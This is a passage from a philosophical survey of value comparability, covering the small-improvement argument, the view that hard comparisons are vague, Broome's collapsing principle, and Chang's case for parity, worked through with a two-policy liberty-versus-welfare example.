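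Dorr and colleagues think it obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good. The example suggests how this could seem obvious and still be false. A policy that scores at least 6 at every defensible weight is better than one that scores below 6 at every defensible weight. The claim could fail only for policies like B, which reach 6 at some defensible weights but not at others, and people may not think of those when they hear "not good".

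Dorr and colleagues consider a related reply, that the inference is safe whenever we know that one thing is good and the other isn't. They object that this doesn't explain why general statements such as "any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy" sound right. The objection is fair, but people may judge such statements by picturing typical cases. Giving up Strong Monotonicity has a real disadvantage, but a smaller one than Dorr and colleagues suggest.

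### Which judgement is false

The small-improvement argument relies on three judgements: that A is not better than B, that B is not better than A, and that A+ (A with 0.2 added to both scores) is not better than B. If one of the two policies is better or they are exactly equal, at least one of these judgements is false. On the simplest version of full comparability, one weight on liberty is correct and nobody knows which, but at least one judgement is false whatever that weight is.

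| Correct weight on liberty | Ranking, best first | False judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.475 | B, A+, A | "B is not better than A" |
| Exactly 0.475 | B and A+ equal, then A | "B is not better than A" |
| Between 0.475 and 0.5 | A+, B, A | "B is not better than A" and "A+ is not better than B" |
| Exactly 0.5 | A+, then A and B equal | "A+ is not better than B" |
| Above 0.5 | A+, A, B | "A is not better than B" and "A+ is not better than B" |

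Suppose the correct weight is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Then A and B each have a 50% chance of being the better option, and there is almost no chance of a tie. A careful judge should therefore say "I don't know which is better", since "neither is better" is almost certainly false. The improvement raises the chance that A is better from 50% to 62.5%, which is too little to settle the matter.

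According to Chang, the philosopher Donald Regan objects to the small-improvement argument on similar grounds. Its examples involve very different options, which are hard to compare, so Regan concludes that we are not justified in saying that neither career is better, only that we are uncertain.

Chang has two replies besides her example of the appointments committee. The first is that if value can be imprecise, some possible pair of careers could have the small-improvement pattern even if we can't identify one. This won't persuade Regan, who denies that value can be imprecise. Chang's second and stronger reply is that the more often people judge that neither option is better, the harder it is to believe that they are always mistaken. It would be especially strange for so many people to overlook trichotomy if it were a conceptual truth.

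Dorr and colleagues offer an explanation of the mistake. We might say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald, but isn't not bald either. Taken literally, that is a contradiction, but we mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. In the same way, someone who says that neither of two comedians is funnier may mean only that neither is definitely funnier, and one of them could still be funnier. Dorr and colleagues add that philosophers tend to hedge when describing hard cases, using phrases such as "might claim" and "rationally judge". This is weak evidence, because Chang's committee reaches its conclusion without hedging.

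The experiments by Messerli and Reuter don't rule out this explanation. Participants could not choose "I can't tell" as an answer, so those who were merely unsure had no better option than "neither".

Dorr and colleagues also suggest that people use "equally good" loosely. The chair of a hiring committee might say that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be silly to object that one candidate's CV would then be better if that candidate had helped to teach one more class. Mentioning a small improvement may push people from a loose standard to a strict one, so that no single standard makes all the premises true. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Messerli and Reuter found that a small improvement settled far more choices between similar options than between very different ones. A looser use of "equally good" explains that only if very different options are also hard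 to compare by the strict standard.

In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) extend the view to preferences. They hold that to prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more, and the Irish for "I prefer tea to coffee" literally means "tea is better with me than coffee". Since "like more" is a comparative, they conclude that anyone with any preferences about two things either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. De Sousa's woman would then have a definite attitude to every sum offered for her virtue, even if she couldn't discover it. They think philosophers have confused having no known preference with having none.

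Dorr and colleagues admit that some readers will count these results against Comparability. A hidden preference is hard to believe in if it shows up neither in what a person feels nor in what they would choose. Dorr and colleagues reply that preferences are not just dispositions to choose, but that doesn't explain what makes it true that the person prefers one option.

### Regan and justified choice

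According to Dorr and colleagues, Regan also has a positive argument for trichotomy, which appeals to the requirements of practical reason. He argues that trichotomy holds for "good" in G. E. Moore's sense, in which goodness is a single property that we can't define in other terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Regan as a defender of strong commensurability, the thesis that one common value gives a true ranking in every conflict of values.

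A single value isn't enough to guarantee a ranking. Chang points out that even if pleasure were the only value, the lazy pleasure of lying in the sun would differ in kind from the sharp pleasure of hearing good news, so the two might still be incomparable. Regan therefore also needs the appeal to practical reason.

Chang, who rejects trichotomy, argues that a justified choice depends on a comparison. Suppose you are judging a piano competition and must give first prize to Anastice or Beatrice, whichever has more musical talent. You choose Anastice and explain that her phrasing was delightful. Beatrice can reply that her own phrasing was even more delightful, or that she was better overall. If she was better overall, your reason fails. Chang concludes that any reason you give can justify the prize only if Anastice compares well enough with Beatrice. If the two can't be compared in talent,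 no award for talent can be justified.

To get from there to trichotomy, we would need to add that some choice is always justified and that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two options can compare. Chang denies the second claim. Regan accepts it and criticises the idea that two options can be roughly equal. So without a separate reason to deny a fourth relation, an argument from justified choice can show at most that options are comparable in Chang's wide sense.

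Raz rejects an earlier step in the argument. *Beyond rationalism* (Bridges, 2023) quotes his view that people normally find "more than one response supported by reasons", with none supported more than the others. If Raz is right, someone can be justified in becoming a clarinettist without ranking that career against law, as long as the reasons for becoming a lawyer aren't stronger.

Chang replies with an example involving two swaps. You have a cup of hot tea, and someone offers you coffee for it. If the two are incomparable in taste and either choice is justified, you may swap. Then they offer you lukewarm tea for the coffee. If those are incomparable too, you may swap again, and you end up with worse tea than you started with.

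Full comparability can explain what went wrong. If the coffee was worse than the hot tea, the first swap was a mistake. If the coffee was at least as good as the hot tea, it was better than the lukewarm tea, so the second swap was a mistake. But if you don't know how coffee compares with tea, you can still make both swaps. A rule against accepting anything worse than what you have already given up would protect you, and you can follow it without ranking tea against coffee. Chang would ask for a principled reason to adopt this rule. Still, the example gives little support to a hidden ranking, and the argument from language supports trichotomy better than the argument from choice does.

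### Can a hidden difference decide?

If the correct weight on liberty were 0.501, A would beat B by 0.008 points. If it were 0.499, B would win by the same amount. It seems incredible that this difference in weight could decide which policy is better when no further thought or evidence could reveal which weight is correct.

Dorr and colleagues answer that we already have to accept hidden cutoffs of this kind. Some careers are good and others aren't, so if we lower a good career's salary cent by cent until the career is no longer good, one particular cent must make the difference. They think a single correct way to weigh different qualities is no harder to believe in than such a cutoff.

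They support this with two series of careers, one in music and one in law, each improving from poor to excellent. They alternate the two in a single sequence, so that someone who believes in incommensurability would say of each career and the next that neither is better. For each neighbouring pair, that person would probably also deny that the later career is good while the earlier one isn't. But these denials can't all be true, because the sequence starts with a career that isn't good and ends with one that is. So a judgement can seem right about every pair and still be false about at least one. Dorr and colleagues suggest that the same is true of "neither is better".

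This is a good answer to the charge that sharp lines are absurd, but it is less convincing about how large a hidden difference could be. Two careers a cent apart are almost the same, so it hardly matters which side of the line each is on. The policies could differ much more. If the correct weight were 0.6, A would be better than B by 0.8 points, four times the improvement that did not settle the question.

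A difference can be large and still hard to detect. Two jars may differ by a hundred coins without anyone being able to tell which has more by looking, even after a coin is added to either jar. Ignorance explains this case well, because we could find the answer by counting the coins. But nobody knows of a way to measure the correct weight on liberty. If there is a correct weight, a forced verdict between the policies could be right or wrong without any argument in the debate being able to show which.

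Epistemicists, philosophers who treat all vagueness as a kind of ignorance, can explain why the weight would stay hidden. They hold that how people use a vague word gives it a sharp boundary, but that slight, unnoticed changes in usage would move the boundary, so nobody can know where it is. This is easier to accept for "bald" than for "better". If a slight change in how people use "better" could make B the better policy, the hidden ranking would seem to be a fact about a word, but people who argue over liberty and welfare think they are arguing about what to do.

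Dorr and colleagues say that one of the three relations always holds, and that hard comparisons are borderline cases, as thinning hair is of baldness. They don't commit themselves to epistemicism, so someone could accept trichotomy and still deny that any hidden fact settles which policy is better.

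## The view that the comparison is indeterminate

The indeterminacy view treats "better" as a vague word and hard comparisons as its borderline cases, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that one of the options is better. The simplest version of full comparability instead holds that a hidden fact, such as the one correct weight on liberty, settles every hard comparison.

### Borderline cases of "bald" and "better"

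A man with no hair is bald, a man with a full head of hair isn't, and some men in between are borderline cases. We could know the number, length and position of every hair on such a man's head and still have no right answer to whether he is bald. Epistemicists say there is an answer we can't know. Those who take vagueness to be indeterminacy say it is neither true nor false that he is bald.

A vague word can have a precise comparative. "Tall" has borderline cases, but "taller than" doesn't, because we measure height on a single scale. *Vague Comparisons* (Constantinescu 2016) contrasts "taller than" with "balder than". In photographs from the late 1920s, Gandhi has short, thinning hair spread evenly over his scalp, while Churchill has longer, thicker hair with empty patches. Neither is definitely balder, because no common scale combines the number, thickness and distribution of hairs.

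Making a word like "intelligent" precise doesn't remove the vagueness in "more intelligent". Suppose Cee scores 97 on a numerical test and 52 on a verbal one, and Dee scores 75 on both. We could stipulate that anyone who scores at least 51 on each test is intelligent. Cee and Dee would then both be intelligent, but we still couldn't say who was more intelligent. Adding the scores would put Dee ahead by one point, but nothing about intelligence requires us to add them.

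"Better" usually combines even more considerations than "balder". Elson suggests in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that hard comparisons arise because the exchange rate between the considerations is vague. That would explain why an option ahead in every respect is always better, and why a large lead in one respect can outweigh a small deficit in another. It would also explain why very different options are almost never exactly tied, since a tie would have to hold at every acceptable exchange rate.

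### What the small-improvement argument leaves open

Espinoza's objection, that the small-improvement argument can't separate incomparability from vagueness, arises because "A is not better than B" has two readings. It can mean that it is false that A is better, or only that it is not definitely true. With the weaker meaning, the argument runs:

1. It is not definitely true that A is better than B, or that B is better than A.
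2. A+ is definitely better than A.
3. It is not definitely true that A+ is better than B.
4. If A and B were definitely equally good, A+ would definitely be better than B.
5. So A and B are not definitely equally good.

This rules out a definite tie, but it doesn't show that A and B are definitely not tied, or that neither is better. All five statements could be true even if trichotomy holds for every pair of options.

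Raz can conclude that two options are incommensurable only if he uses the stronger meaning, on which it is false that either option is better. Broome (1997) says in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* that Raz chooses this meaning deliberately, while most other philosophers use wording that fits either meaning.

Our judgements about cases don't clearly support the stronger meaning. The appointments committee in Chang's example would say "neither is more talented" if that were definitely so, but it might also say this if it had found only that there was no definite answer. Espinoza's objection therefore succeeds against the argument as it stands, though it gives no positive reason to think hard comparisons are vague.

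### Making "better" precise

Philosophers often analyse vagueness by considering all the acceptable ways of making a word completely precise, which they call its sharpenings. One sharpening of "bald" might apply to anyone with fewer than 1,000 hairs, and another to anyone with fewer than 1,001. The theory, known as supervaluation, classifies claims as follows:

- **Definitely true:** true on every acceptable sharpening.
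- **Definitely false:** false on every acceptable sharpening.
- **Indeterminate:** true on some acceptable sharpenings and false on others.

In the two-policy example, each weight on liberty from 0.4 to 0.6 can count as a sharpening of "better". A+ is again policy A with 0.2 added to both scores.

| Claim | Weights at which it is true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Above 0.5 | Indeterminate |
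| B is better than A | Below 0.5 | Indeterminate |
| A and B are equally good | Exactly 0.5 | Indeterminate |
| One of them is better, or they are equally good | All | Definitely true |
| A+ is better than A | All | Definitely true |
| A+ is better than B | Above 0.475 | Indeterminate |
| Neither A nor B is better, and A+ is not better than B | None | Definitely false |

Trichotomy holds at every weight, so it is definitely true of A and B, even though none of the three relations definitely holds. Similarly, it is definitely true that a borderline bald man is either bald or not bald, although neither is definitely true of him. A forced verdict for A would be correct on some sharpenings and incorrect on others.

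The last row is a problem for the view. People who find the small-improvement argument convincing accept all the judgements in it, but on these sharpenings they can't all be true. Defenders of indeterminacy have to reply, as Dorr and colleagues do, that people mean only "neither is definitely better", which is true.

The earlier rule that made A and B incommensurable resembles an approach by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen counts one social arrangement as better than another if it ranks higher under every acceptable way of weighing people's interests. Broome points out that Sen says when an arrangement is better but not when it fails to be better. If an arrangement fails to be better only when it ranks higher under none of the weightings, the result is indeterminacy rather than incommensurability.

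Whether trichotomy is definitely true also depends on which sharpenings are acceptable. A follower of Raz might propose "wins at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6" as an acceptable way to make "better" precise. On that sharpening A and B would have no ranking, so trichotomy would be indeterminate. Broome shows that if a comparative is vague in this way, at least some of its sharpenings must rank every pair. He concedes that logic alone doesn't require all of them to do so, and bases his claim that they all do on his doubt that comparatives with such gaps in ranking exist.

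The theory can also explain why an improvement matters even when it leaves the comparison indeterminate. Broome proposes that one claim is truer than another if it is true on every sharpening on which the other is true, and on some others. "A+ is better than B" is truer than "A is better than B" because it is true at every weight above 0.475, not just those above 0.5. But "A+ is better than B" is neither truer nor less true than "B is better than A+", since no weight makes both true.

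Under full comparability, A+ had a 62.5% chance of being better than B. On the indeterminacy view there is no correct weight, so 62.5% is only the share of the range of weights in which A+ is better.

### Broome's collapsing argument

A comparison could be vague in some places and definitely incommensurable in others. Perhaps some pairs of careers definitely have no ranking, and vagueness affects only where such pairs begin and end. Broome argues that this combination is impossible, using what he calls the collapsing principle:

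If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.

Broome supports it with an example about Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians. Each new suburb must go to the greatest Australian who doesn't have one yet. Suppose only Exe and Wye are left, and the claim that Wye is greater is false, while the claim that Exe is greater is either true or indeterminate. Broome says it would be quite wrong to give the suburb to Wye. Since the prize is for greatness alone, he concludes that Exe must be greater.

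Elson sets out the argument with a philosophy job and a series of banking jobs that differ only in salary:

1. Suppose the philosophy job is definitely incommensurable with every banking job that pays from 100 to 150 (in thousands of dollars, say).
2. Suppose this range has a vague upper edge, so that it is indeterminate whether the banking job paying 151 is incommensurable with the philosophy job or better than it.
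3. It is false that the philosophy job is better than the banking job paying 150, so it is also false that it is better than the one paying 151.
4. From step 2, it is not false that the banking job paying 151 is better than the philosophy job.
5. By the collapsing principle, the banking job paying 151 is better, which contradicts step 2.

So a range of definitely incommensurable jobs would need perfectly sharp boundaries. At some exact salary, "the banking job is better" would change from false to true, and nobody could detect where. Broome finds this incredible and concludes that there is no such range. If the whole range is vague, the problem doesn't arise. "The banking job is better" and "the philosophy job is better" are then both indeterminate throughout the range, so neither job has the one-sided advantage that the principle requires.

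But the indeterminacy view also has a sharp boundary. If we add 0.79 to both of policy A's scores, it is indeterminate whether A is better than B, but if we add 0.81, A is definitely better. Broome admits that such boundaries are hard to believe in and calls his view "the lesser of two evils". At this boundary, the claim that A is better changes from indeterminate to true, which is less abrupt than a change from false to true.

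### Objections to the collapsing principle

The philosopher Erik Carlson offered an early counterexample. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that definitely matters, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. It is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. Beth is definitely not better than Alf, yet it seems indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. According to Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Broome replied that the example simply assumes that a quality can be indeterminately relevant.

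Elson's own counterexample avoids that reply. Elson prefers holidays in large countries, but doesn't care about size when comparing two large countries or two that aren't large. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Suppose the three are otherwise equally good destinations. Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is not false that France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle therefore implies that France is better than Ireland, which is true only if France is large. By the same reasoning, China is better than France, which is true only if France is not large. So the principle produces a contradiction from the ordinary assumption that France is a borderline case.

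In a later paper, *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome accepts this counterexample and concedes that the principle is not always true. He still finds it attractive for ordinary comparisons, because Elson's preference is so contrived. Constantinescu defends the principle only for vagueness that would remain if we made simple words such as "large" precise. This includes the vagueness about Cee's and Dee's intelligence but excludes examples like Elson's, where the vagueness comes from such a word. In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, Gustafsson (2018) denies that the principle rules out borderline cases, but still rejects it as implausible.

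Even the restricted version faces a problem in the two-policy example. If we add exactly 0.8 to both of A's scores, A and B tie at a weight of 0.4, and A wins at every higher weight. B is then definitely not better, but A isn't definitely better either, because of the tie. A defender could blame the artificially exact limit of 0.4. Broome reports that other philosophers have proposed a weaker principle that avoids the problem by requiring only that x be definitely better than y or equally good. This would still exclude definite incommensurability, but Broome sees no independent reason to accept it. Raz would have no reason to accept it either, since he thinks an option can fail to be worse without being at least as good.

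The suburb example is also less decisive than it looks. Suppose one envelope contains at least as much money as another, and possibly more. You should take the first because you can't end up with less, but that doesn't show that it contains more. Giving the suburb to Exe could be right for a similar reason, even if Exe isn't definitely greater.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, also challenges the claim that vagueness rules out incommensurability, using a formal model of value relations that allows both. Since the collapsing principle has counterexamples and its main support is weak, Broome's argument doesn't show that definite incommensurability is impossible.

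### The case without the principle

Elson defends the indeterminacy view without the collapsing principle, arguing that it assumes less than its rivals. Everyone has to accept that some evaluative words are vague. Whether a donation of £5 a month is stingy can depend on whether the donor is rich, so if it is indeterminate whether the donor is rich, it is indeterminate whether the donation is stingy. If vague exchange rates already produce hard comparisons, we need a reason to believe in definite incommensurability as well. This argument puts the burden of proof on Raz and Chang but can't refute them.

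Broome's later paper adds an argument from sequences of choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French Forces. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain, then changes his mind the next day, when only a more dangerous one is available. He ends up with a worse option than the one he turned down.

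If staying is definitely incommensurable with each passage, neither choice seems wrong on its own. If the comparison is instead vague, then on every sharpening either the safe passage is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous passage. So the student definitely made at least one wrong choice, though it may be indeterminate which.

The policies have the same structure. Choosing B over A+ is a mistake at every weight above 0.475, and then giving up B for A is a mistake at every weight below 0.5. So at every weight at least one of the two choices is a mistake, and between 0.475 and 0.5 both are.

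This explains what is wrong with the whole sequence better than definite incommensurability does, unless we add a rule linking the two choices. But it gives little guidance on the second day. Broome denies that the student's first choice obliges him to stay, and Elson admits to having no convincing theory of such sequences.

### Chang's argument from stipulation

Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that hard comparisons are not borderline cases. She needs to rule out vagueness because she wants to explain these comparisons by a fourth relation, parity. Elson objects in *Heaps and Chains* (2014) that one of her arguments for parity depends on the vagueness of "comparable".

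She argues against vagueness by considering what remains open after someone makes an arbitrary decision. Suppose that in a game, Jack must sort people into a "bald" pile and a "not bald" pile. Herbert is a borderline case, and Jack knows all the facts about his hair. Jack could just as well flip a coin to decide where Herbert goes. If another player, Jill, puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack don't really disagree, because they have only made different stipulations.

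Suppose Jack has to decide whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Chang thinks a coin flip would not be an appropriate way to settle this. If Jack and Jill gave different answers, they would have a substantive disagreement and could argue about it. Chang concludes that the comparison is not a borderline case.

Chang returns to the argument in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*. According to Zeller's *Against metaphysics by fiat* (2025), she holds that it is indeterminate whether Herbert is bald, but that a stipulation can settle the question completely. She thinks hard comparisons differ because the question remains after any stipulation.

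A defender of indeterminacy can answer that this begs the question. Chang's example of a borderline case that stipulation fully settles is baldness. If hard comparisons are borderline cases too, then stipulation doesn't settle every borderline case, and her general claim is false. To apply the claim to Mozart and Michelangelo, we would already have to know that comparing them isn't a borderline case. Zeller notes that Chang's account also seems to rule out moral vagueness altogether, since we presumably can't settle a moral question by stipulation.

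Elson challenges the contrast by arguing that hard comparisons also call for an arbitrary choice. If Jack and Jill agree that neither artist was more creative, Jack can't also have reasons based on creativity for calling Mozart more creative. Elson also compares two ways of filling the last place at a university when one applicant has test scores about 5% higher and the other has done somewhat more volunteering. In one version, the selectors must admit the better candidate. In the other, they must admit the applicant with higher scores unless that person has done "substantially fewer" hours of volunteering, and it is vague whether this applicant has. Elson thinks the selectors would have to choose arbitrarily in both versions. Chang could reply that they would still have something to argue about in the first version, so the example is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares her intuition about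 Mozart.

Zeller argues that stipulation doesn't settle even whether Herbert is bald. Suppose Herbert has 1,001 hairs, and Jack declares that "bald" means having fewer than 1,002. Herbert is bald on that definition, but the original question didn't use Jack's definition. Someone with authority over the rules of a ball game can declare that a ball landing on the line counts as a goal, but nobody has that authority over the word "bald". Whatever Jack declares, Herbert still resembles both bald men and men who aren't bald, so we still have reasons for each answer.

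Elson's and Zeller's replies are compatible, because deciding what to do with Herbert is different from establishing whether he is bald. Jack can put him in either pile, but that doesn't make him bald. Likewise, a government could adopt a weight of 0.55 and carry out policy A without making A the better policy. The indeterminacy view can therefore accept that a substantive question about the policies remains after a weight is stipulated.

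Defenders of the indeterminacy view still have to explain why people keep arguing about hard comparisons when few would argue about Herbert. Often people may be arguing about which weights are acceptable. If one side showed that no weight below 0.52 was defensible, A would definitely be better, so the argument would be worth having. But once the range of acceptable weights is fixed, the view implies that there is nothing more to discover about which policy is better. An opponent who thinks there is needs evidence beyond the fact that people continue to disagree.

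## Parity and rough equality

Ruth Chang agrees with Raz that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative and that they weren't equally creative. Unlike defenders of indeterminacy, she thinks this is definitely true. But she denies that the two artists are incomparable. She thinks they are on a par, and that parity is a fourth way for options to compare in value, which holds when they are comparable but neither is better or worse and they aren't equally good.

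Chang argues that our idea of comparability doesn't fix in advance how many ways of comparing there are. If "comparable" simply meant "better, worse or equally good", there couldn't be a fourth relation, and the dispute over parity would be about a word. Against this reading, she imagines people who recognise only "better" and "worse", and who therefore call two things incomparable whenever neither is better. We would think these people had overlooked equality, not that they used a word differently. Chang suggests that most philosophers have likewise overlooked parity.

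The fourth relation is harder to describe. In early work, Chang explained it through differences in value. If one option is better, the difference has a size and favours that option. If two options are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither, just as London and Glasgow are 345 miles apart without the distance favouring either city. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that distance belongs to a pair of cities, not to each city separately. When two things each have an amount of something, such as length or price, any difference in that amount favours one of them. If the difference is one of kind, Carlson adds, parity starts to look like incomparability.

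The comparison with distance therefore explains little about parity, but parity might still exist. Chang's main argument is meant to show that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable in some way, whatever that way is.

### The chaining argument

The argument uses Talentlessi again, this time as a hopeless sculptor.

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative.
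2. Mozart and Talentlessi are comparable, because Mozart is more creative.
3. A series of possible sculptors leads from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi. Each is just like the one before, except for being slightly weaker in one respect that matters to creativity.
4. Between two very different artists, a small difference in one respect can't turn comparability into incomparability.
5. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and so on as far as Michelangelo.
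6. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.

If the argument works, there is a fourth relation. Chang calls step 4 the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. She finds it hard to believe that a career in hang-gliding and one in corporate law could become comparable, or stop being comparable, because one of them changed very slightly in a single respect.

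She doesn't assume that comparability is transitive. If it were, she wouldn't need the series, since Mozart and Michelangelo are both comparable with Talentlessi. But a believer in incomparability would reject that assumption, because two careers can both be better than a terrible third one without being comparable with each other.

Chang restricts the principle because some rules for comparing options break it. Suppose economists rank social states by the Pareto rule, which makes one state better than another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Your well-being and mine are 10 and 9 in one state, and 9 and 10 in another. Neither state is better by this rule, and they are incomparable. If your well-being in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes better than the first. So a small difference in one respect has made incomparable states comparable. Chang therefore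 applies the principle only where we compare options by balancing their good and bad points against each other, which the Pareto rule does not do.

Step 3 also needs care, because many small changes can add up to a new kind of value. Raising a lawyer's salary from $82,000 to $515,600 might move the lawyer into the upper class, an advantage the original career didn't offer. The careers in the series would then differ in more than salary. Chang replies that she needs only one series without such a jump, and the sculptors seem to provide it.

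### A small step between two policies

The two-policy example shows where comparability begins and ends. Policy B scores 4 on liberty and 8 on welfare. Policy A's welfare score stays at 4 while its liberty score falls from 8. When A's liberty score is 6.6, B is better at every defensible weight on liberty, from 0.4 to 0.6. When it is 6.7, A scores higher at a weight of 0.6, by 5.62 to 5.6, so neither policy wins at every defensible weight.

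A follower of Raz can say that comparability ends between 6.6 and 6.7. Very little changes at that step, since B goes from winning at every defensible weight to winning at almost every one. The claim would sound incredible if we thought of comparability as something substantial that a step of 0.1 destroys. The break is sharp only because "every" allows no exceptions, as in the Pareto rule, which requires that nobody be worse off.

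Chang could say that the example therefore falls outside her principle. But at each of the weights, we are balancing liberty against welfare. Balancing can evidently produce the same kind of break as the Pareto rule when more than one way of balancing is defensible.

In *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, Boot (2008) argues against the principle using three careers. Career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, career B scores 5 and 10, and career C scores 1 and 5. C is worse than B in both respects, so we can see that B is better without weighing salary against environment. If C's salary rises towards A's, it eventually passes B's, and then we have to weigh the two. Chang and Raz disagree about whether we can, so being able to compare B with the original C doesn't show that we can compare B with A.

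Chang could start from a career that pays more than B but is still clearly worse. Boot replies that if it pays only a few cents more, we can ignore the cents, and if it pays much more, it may no longer be clear that B is better. This reply isn't always available. With a liberty score of 6.6, policy A beats policy B on liberty by 2.6 points but is still worse overall at every defensible weight, so the two are comparable even though each has a real advantage.

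Boot's further objection applies better to the policies. At some point in the series, the reasons stop favouring one option and permit either. Several philosophers regard that change as the mark of incomparability, and anyone who relies on the principle simply assumes that they are wrong.

*Parity and Comparability* (Andersson 2016) makes a similar charge, that the principle may take for granted what Chang set out to prove. We can link almost any hard pair to an easy one by small steps, so accepting the principle means giving up nearly every supposed case of incomparability. Chang would answer that incomparability remains possible where good and bad points can't be balanced. But someone who thinks two careers are incomparable is likely to think their good and bad points can't be fully balanced either.

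Carlson's attempt to define parity leads to the same difficulty. Carlson calls option A "almost better" than option B if A isn't better than B, but either everything better than A is also better than B, or everything worse than B is also worse than A. A and B are on a par if neither is better than the other and there is some third option C such that either C is better than one of them and almost better than the other, or one of them is better than C and the other is almost better than C.

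By this definition the two policies are on a par, because adding exactly 0.8 to both of A's scores produces a policy that is better than A and almost better than B. But they would be on a par even if every weight from 0 to 1 were defensible. A policy scoring 9 on liberty and 8 on welfare would be better than A at every weight, and would fail to be better than B only because it ties with B at a weight of 0. It is hard to see how anyone who believes in incomparability could accept that so little makes two policies comparable. Carlson relies on the chaining argument to defend this standard, and doesn't claim that any two options actually are on a par.

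### The puzzle of the heap

Elson suggests that the small-difference principle seems true because "comparable with Mozart" may have no sharp boundary. When a term has no sharp boundary, a small change never seems to affect whether it applies. For example, one more pound never seems to make anyone rich. Michelangelo could be definitely incomparable with Mozart and Talentlessi definitely worse than Mozart, with borderline cases between them. The principle would then seem true at every step, but the conclusion drawn from it would still be false.

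If the boundary is sharp, the chaining argument avoids the puzzle of the heap, but the principle rules out such a boundary, so anyone who believes in one will reject the principle from the start. Chang would have to defend the principle some other way, and the series of sculptors would then add nothing.

Chang anticipated the worry about heaps and gave several answers. One is that an argument of this form can be sound. Zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number gives another, so we never reach anything that isn't a natural number by repeatedly adding one. She also suggests that "comparable" isn't vague, because it doesn't come in degrees. Two things can't be slightly comparable in the way that one thing can be slightly better than another. She admits that this may not be decisive.

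One of her answers concerns Michelangelo himself. Suppose he is definitely neither better nor worse than Mozart, and definitely not equally good. If those were the only ways the two could compare, they would clearly be incomparable. So anyone who says it is unclear whether they are comparable has conceded that a fourth relation is possible.

This is correct about Michelangelo, but Elson's borderline cases are sculptors further down the series. It is unclear whether these sculptors are worse than Mozart, and so whether they are comparable with him, even if there is no fourth relation. Broome's collapsing principle would rule out this kind of vague boundary, but it has counterexamples. Elson's objection therefore succeeds. As Elson accepts, it doesn't show that parity is false, or even that the chaining argument's conclusion is false. To show that the conclusion is false, we would already have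 to know that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

Chang's example of two almost identical versions of Eunice, the philosopher who applied for the post, is better evidence for comparability. It would be strange to call the two versions incomparable, and we don't need a long series of small steps to see this. But the example supports comparability only for very similar options. It doesn't show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, or that a lawyer's career and a clarinettist's are.

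### What parity adds to a choice

If Chang is right that a justified choice depends on a comparison, parity lets reason guide many hard choices that would otherwise be beyond it. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang, 2005) describes this as giving practical reason a "voice".

Boot replies that this voice would tell us nothing new. If one option is better, we ought to choose it. If two options are equally good, it doesn't matter which we choose. If they are on a par, we may choose either and have no overall reason to prefer one, but the choice may matter a great deal. The same is true if, as Raz holds, the options are incomparable. Learning that two careers are on a par therefore doesn't help someone choose between them.

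Chang's answer depends on series of choices, like the two swaps that left someone with lukewarm tea instead of hot. She distinguishes three situations:

- **Equally good options.** You may choose either, whatever else you have chosen.
- **Options on a par.** You may choose either, as long as the choice fits with your earlier ones. If you have turned down A+ for B, you may not now give up B for A.
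- **Incomparable options.** Reason gives no answer, not even that you may choose either.

Parity would then have a role of its own, since options on a par differ both from equal options and from incomparable ones.

Boot accepts the contrast with equal options but not the contrast with incomparable ones. A person choosing among incomparable options can also end up with A instead of A+, and can avoid this in the same way, by taking earlier choices into account. Chang acknowledges in a footnote that the problem arises for incomparable options too, but attributes it in that case to the silence of reason. Boot also points out that Chang says choosing either of two incomparable options is permissible, two pages before she says reason gives no answer about them.

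Boot is right about the practical question, because both views permit the same choices and need the same rule against ending up worse off. Chang may still be right that the explanation differs, since "reasons permit either option" is a different claim from "reasons don't apply here". But Raz also makes the first claim, since he thinks reasons rule out bad options and leave us free to choose among the rest.

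Boot thinks the remaining freedom is more troubling for groups than for individuals. A person can regard choosing law over music as part of becoming who they are, but a divided public choosing between two policies usually has no common will to express. Those who wanted the rejected policy can fairly say that nobody has shown their reasons to be weaker, and parity doesn't answer this complaint.

### Permissible preferences

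Another account of parity starts from which preferences are permissible. Joshua Gert proposed the basic idea in 2004, and Rabinowicz (2008) developed it into a general theory in *Value Relations*. The account belongs to an old tradition that explains value through fitting attitudes. In this tradition, to call something admirable is to say that it is fitting to admire it. For comparisons, the relevant attitude is preference.

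Gert's contribution was to distinguish preferences we are required to have from those we are merely permitted to have. With the covering consideration fixed, and assuming that people know the options well, the definitions are:

- **A is better than B** if preferring A is required.
- **A and B are equally good** if indifference between them is required.
- **A and B are on a par** if preferring A is permissible and preferring B is permissible too.
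- **A and B are incomparable** if it is not permissible to prefer either or to be indifferent.

Rabinowicz also defined two options as incomparable when a person is required to have no comparative attitude toward them. The reasons for a preference must come from the options themselves. If someone offers you money to prefer B, you may have a reason to try, but that doesn't make B better.

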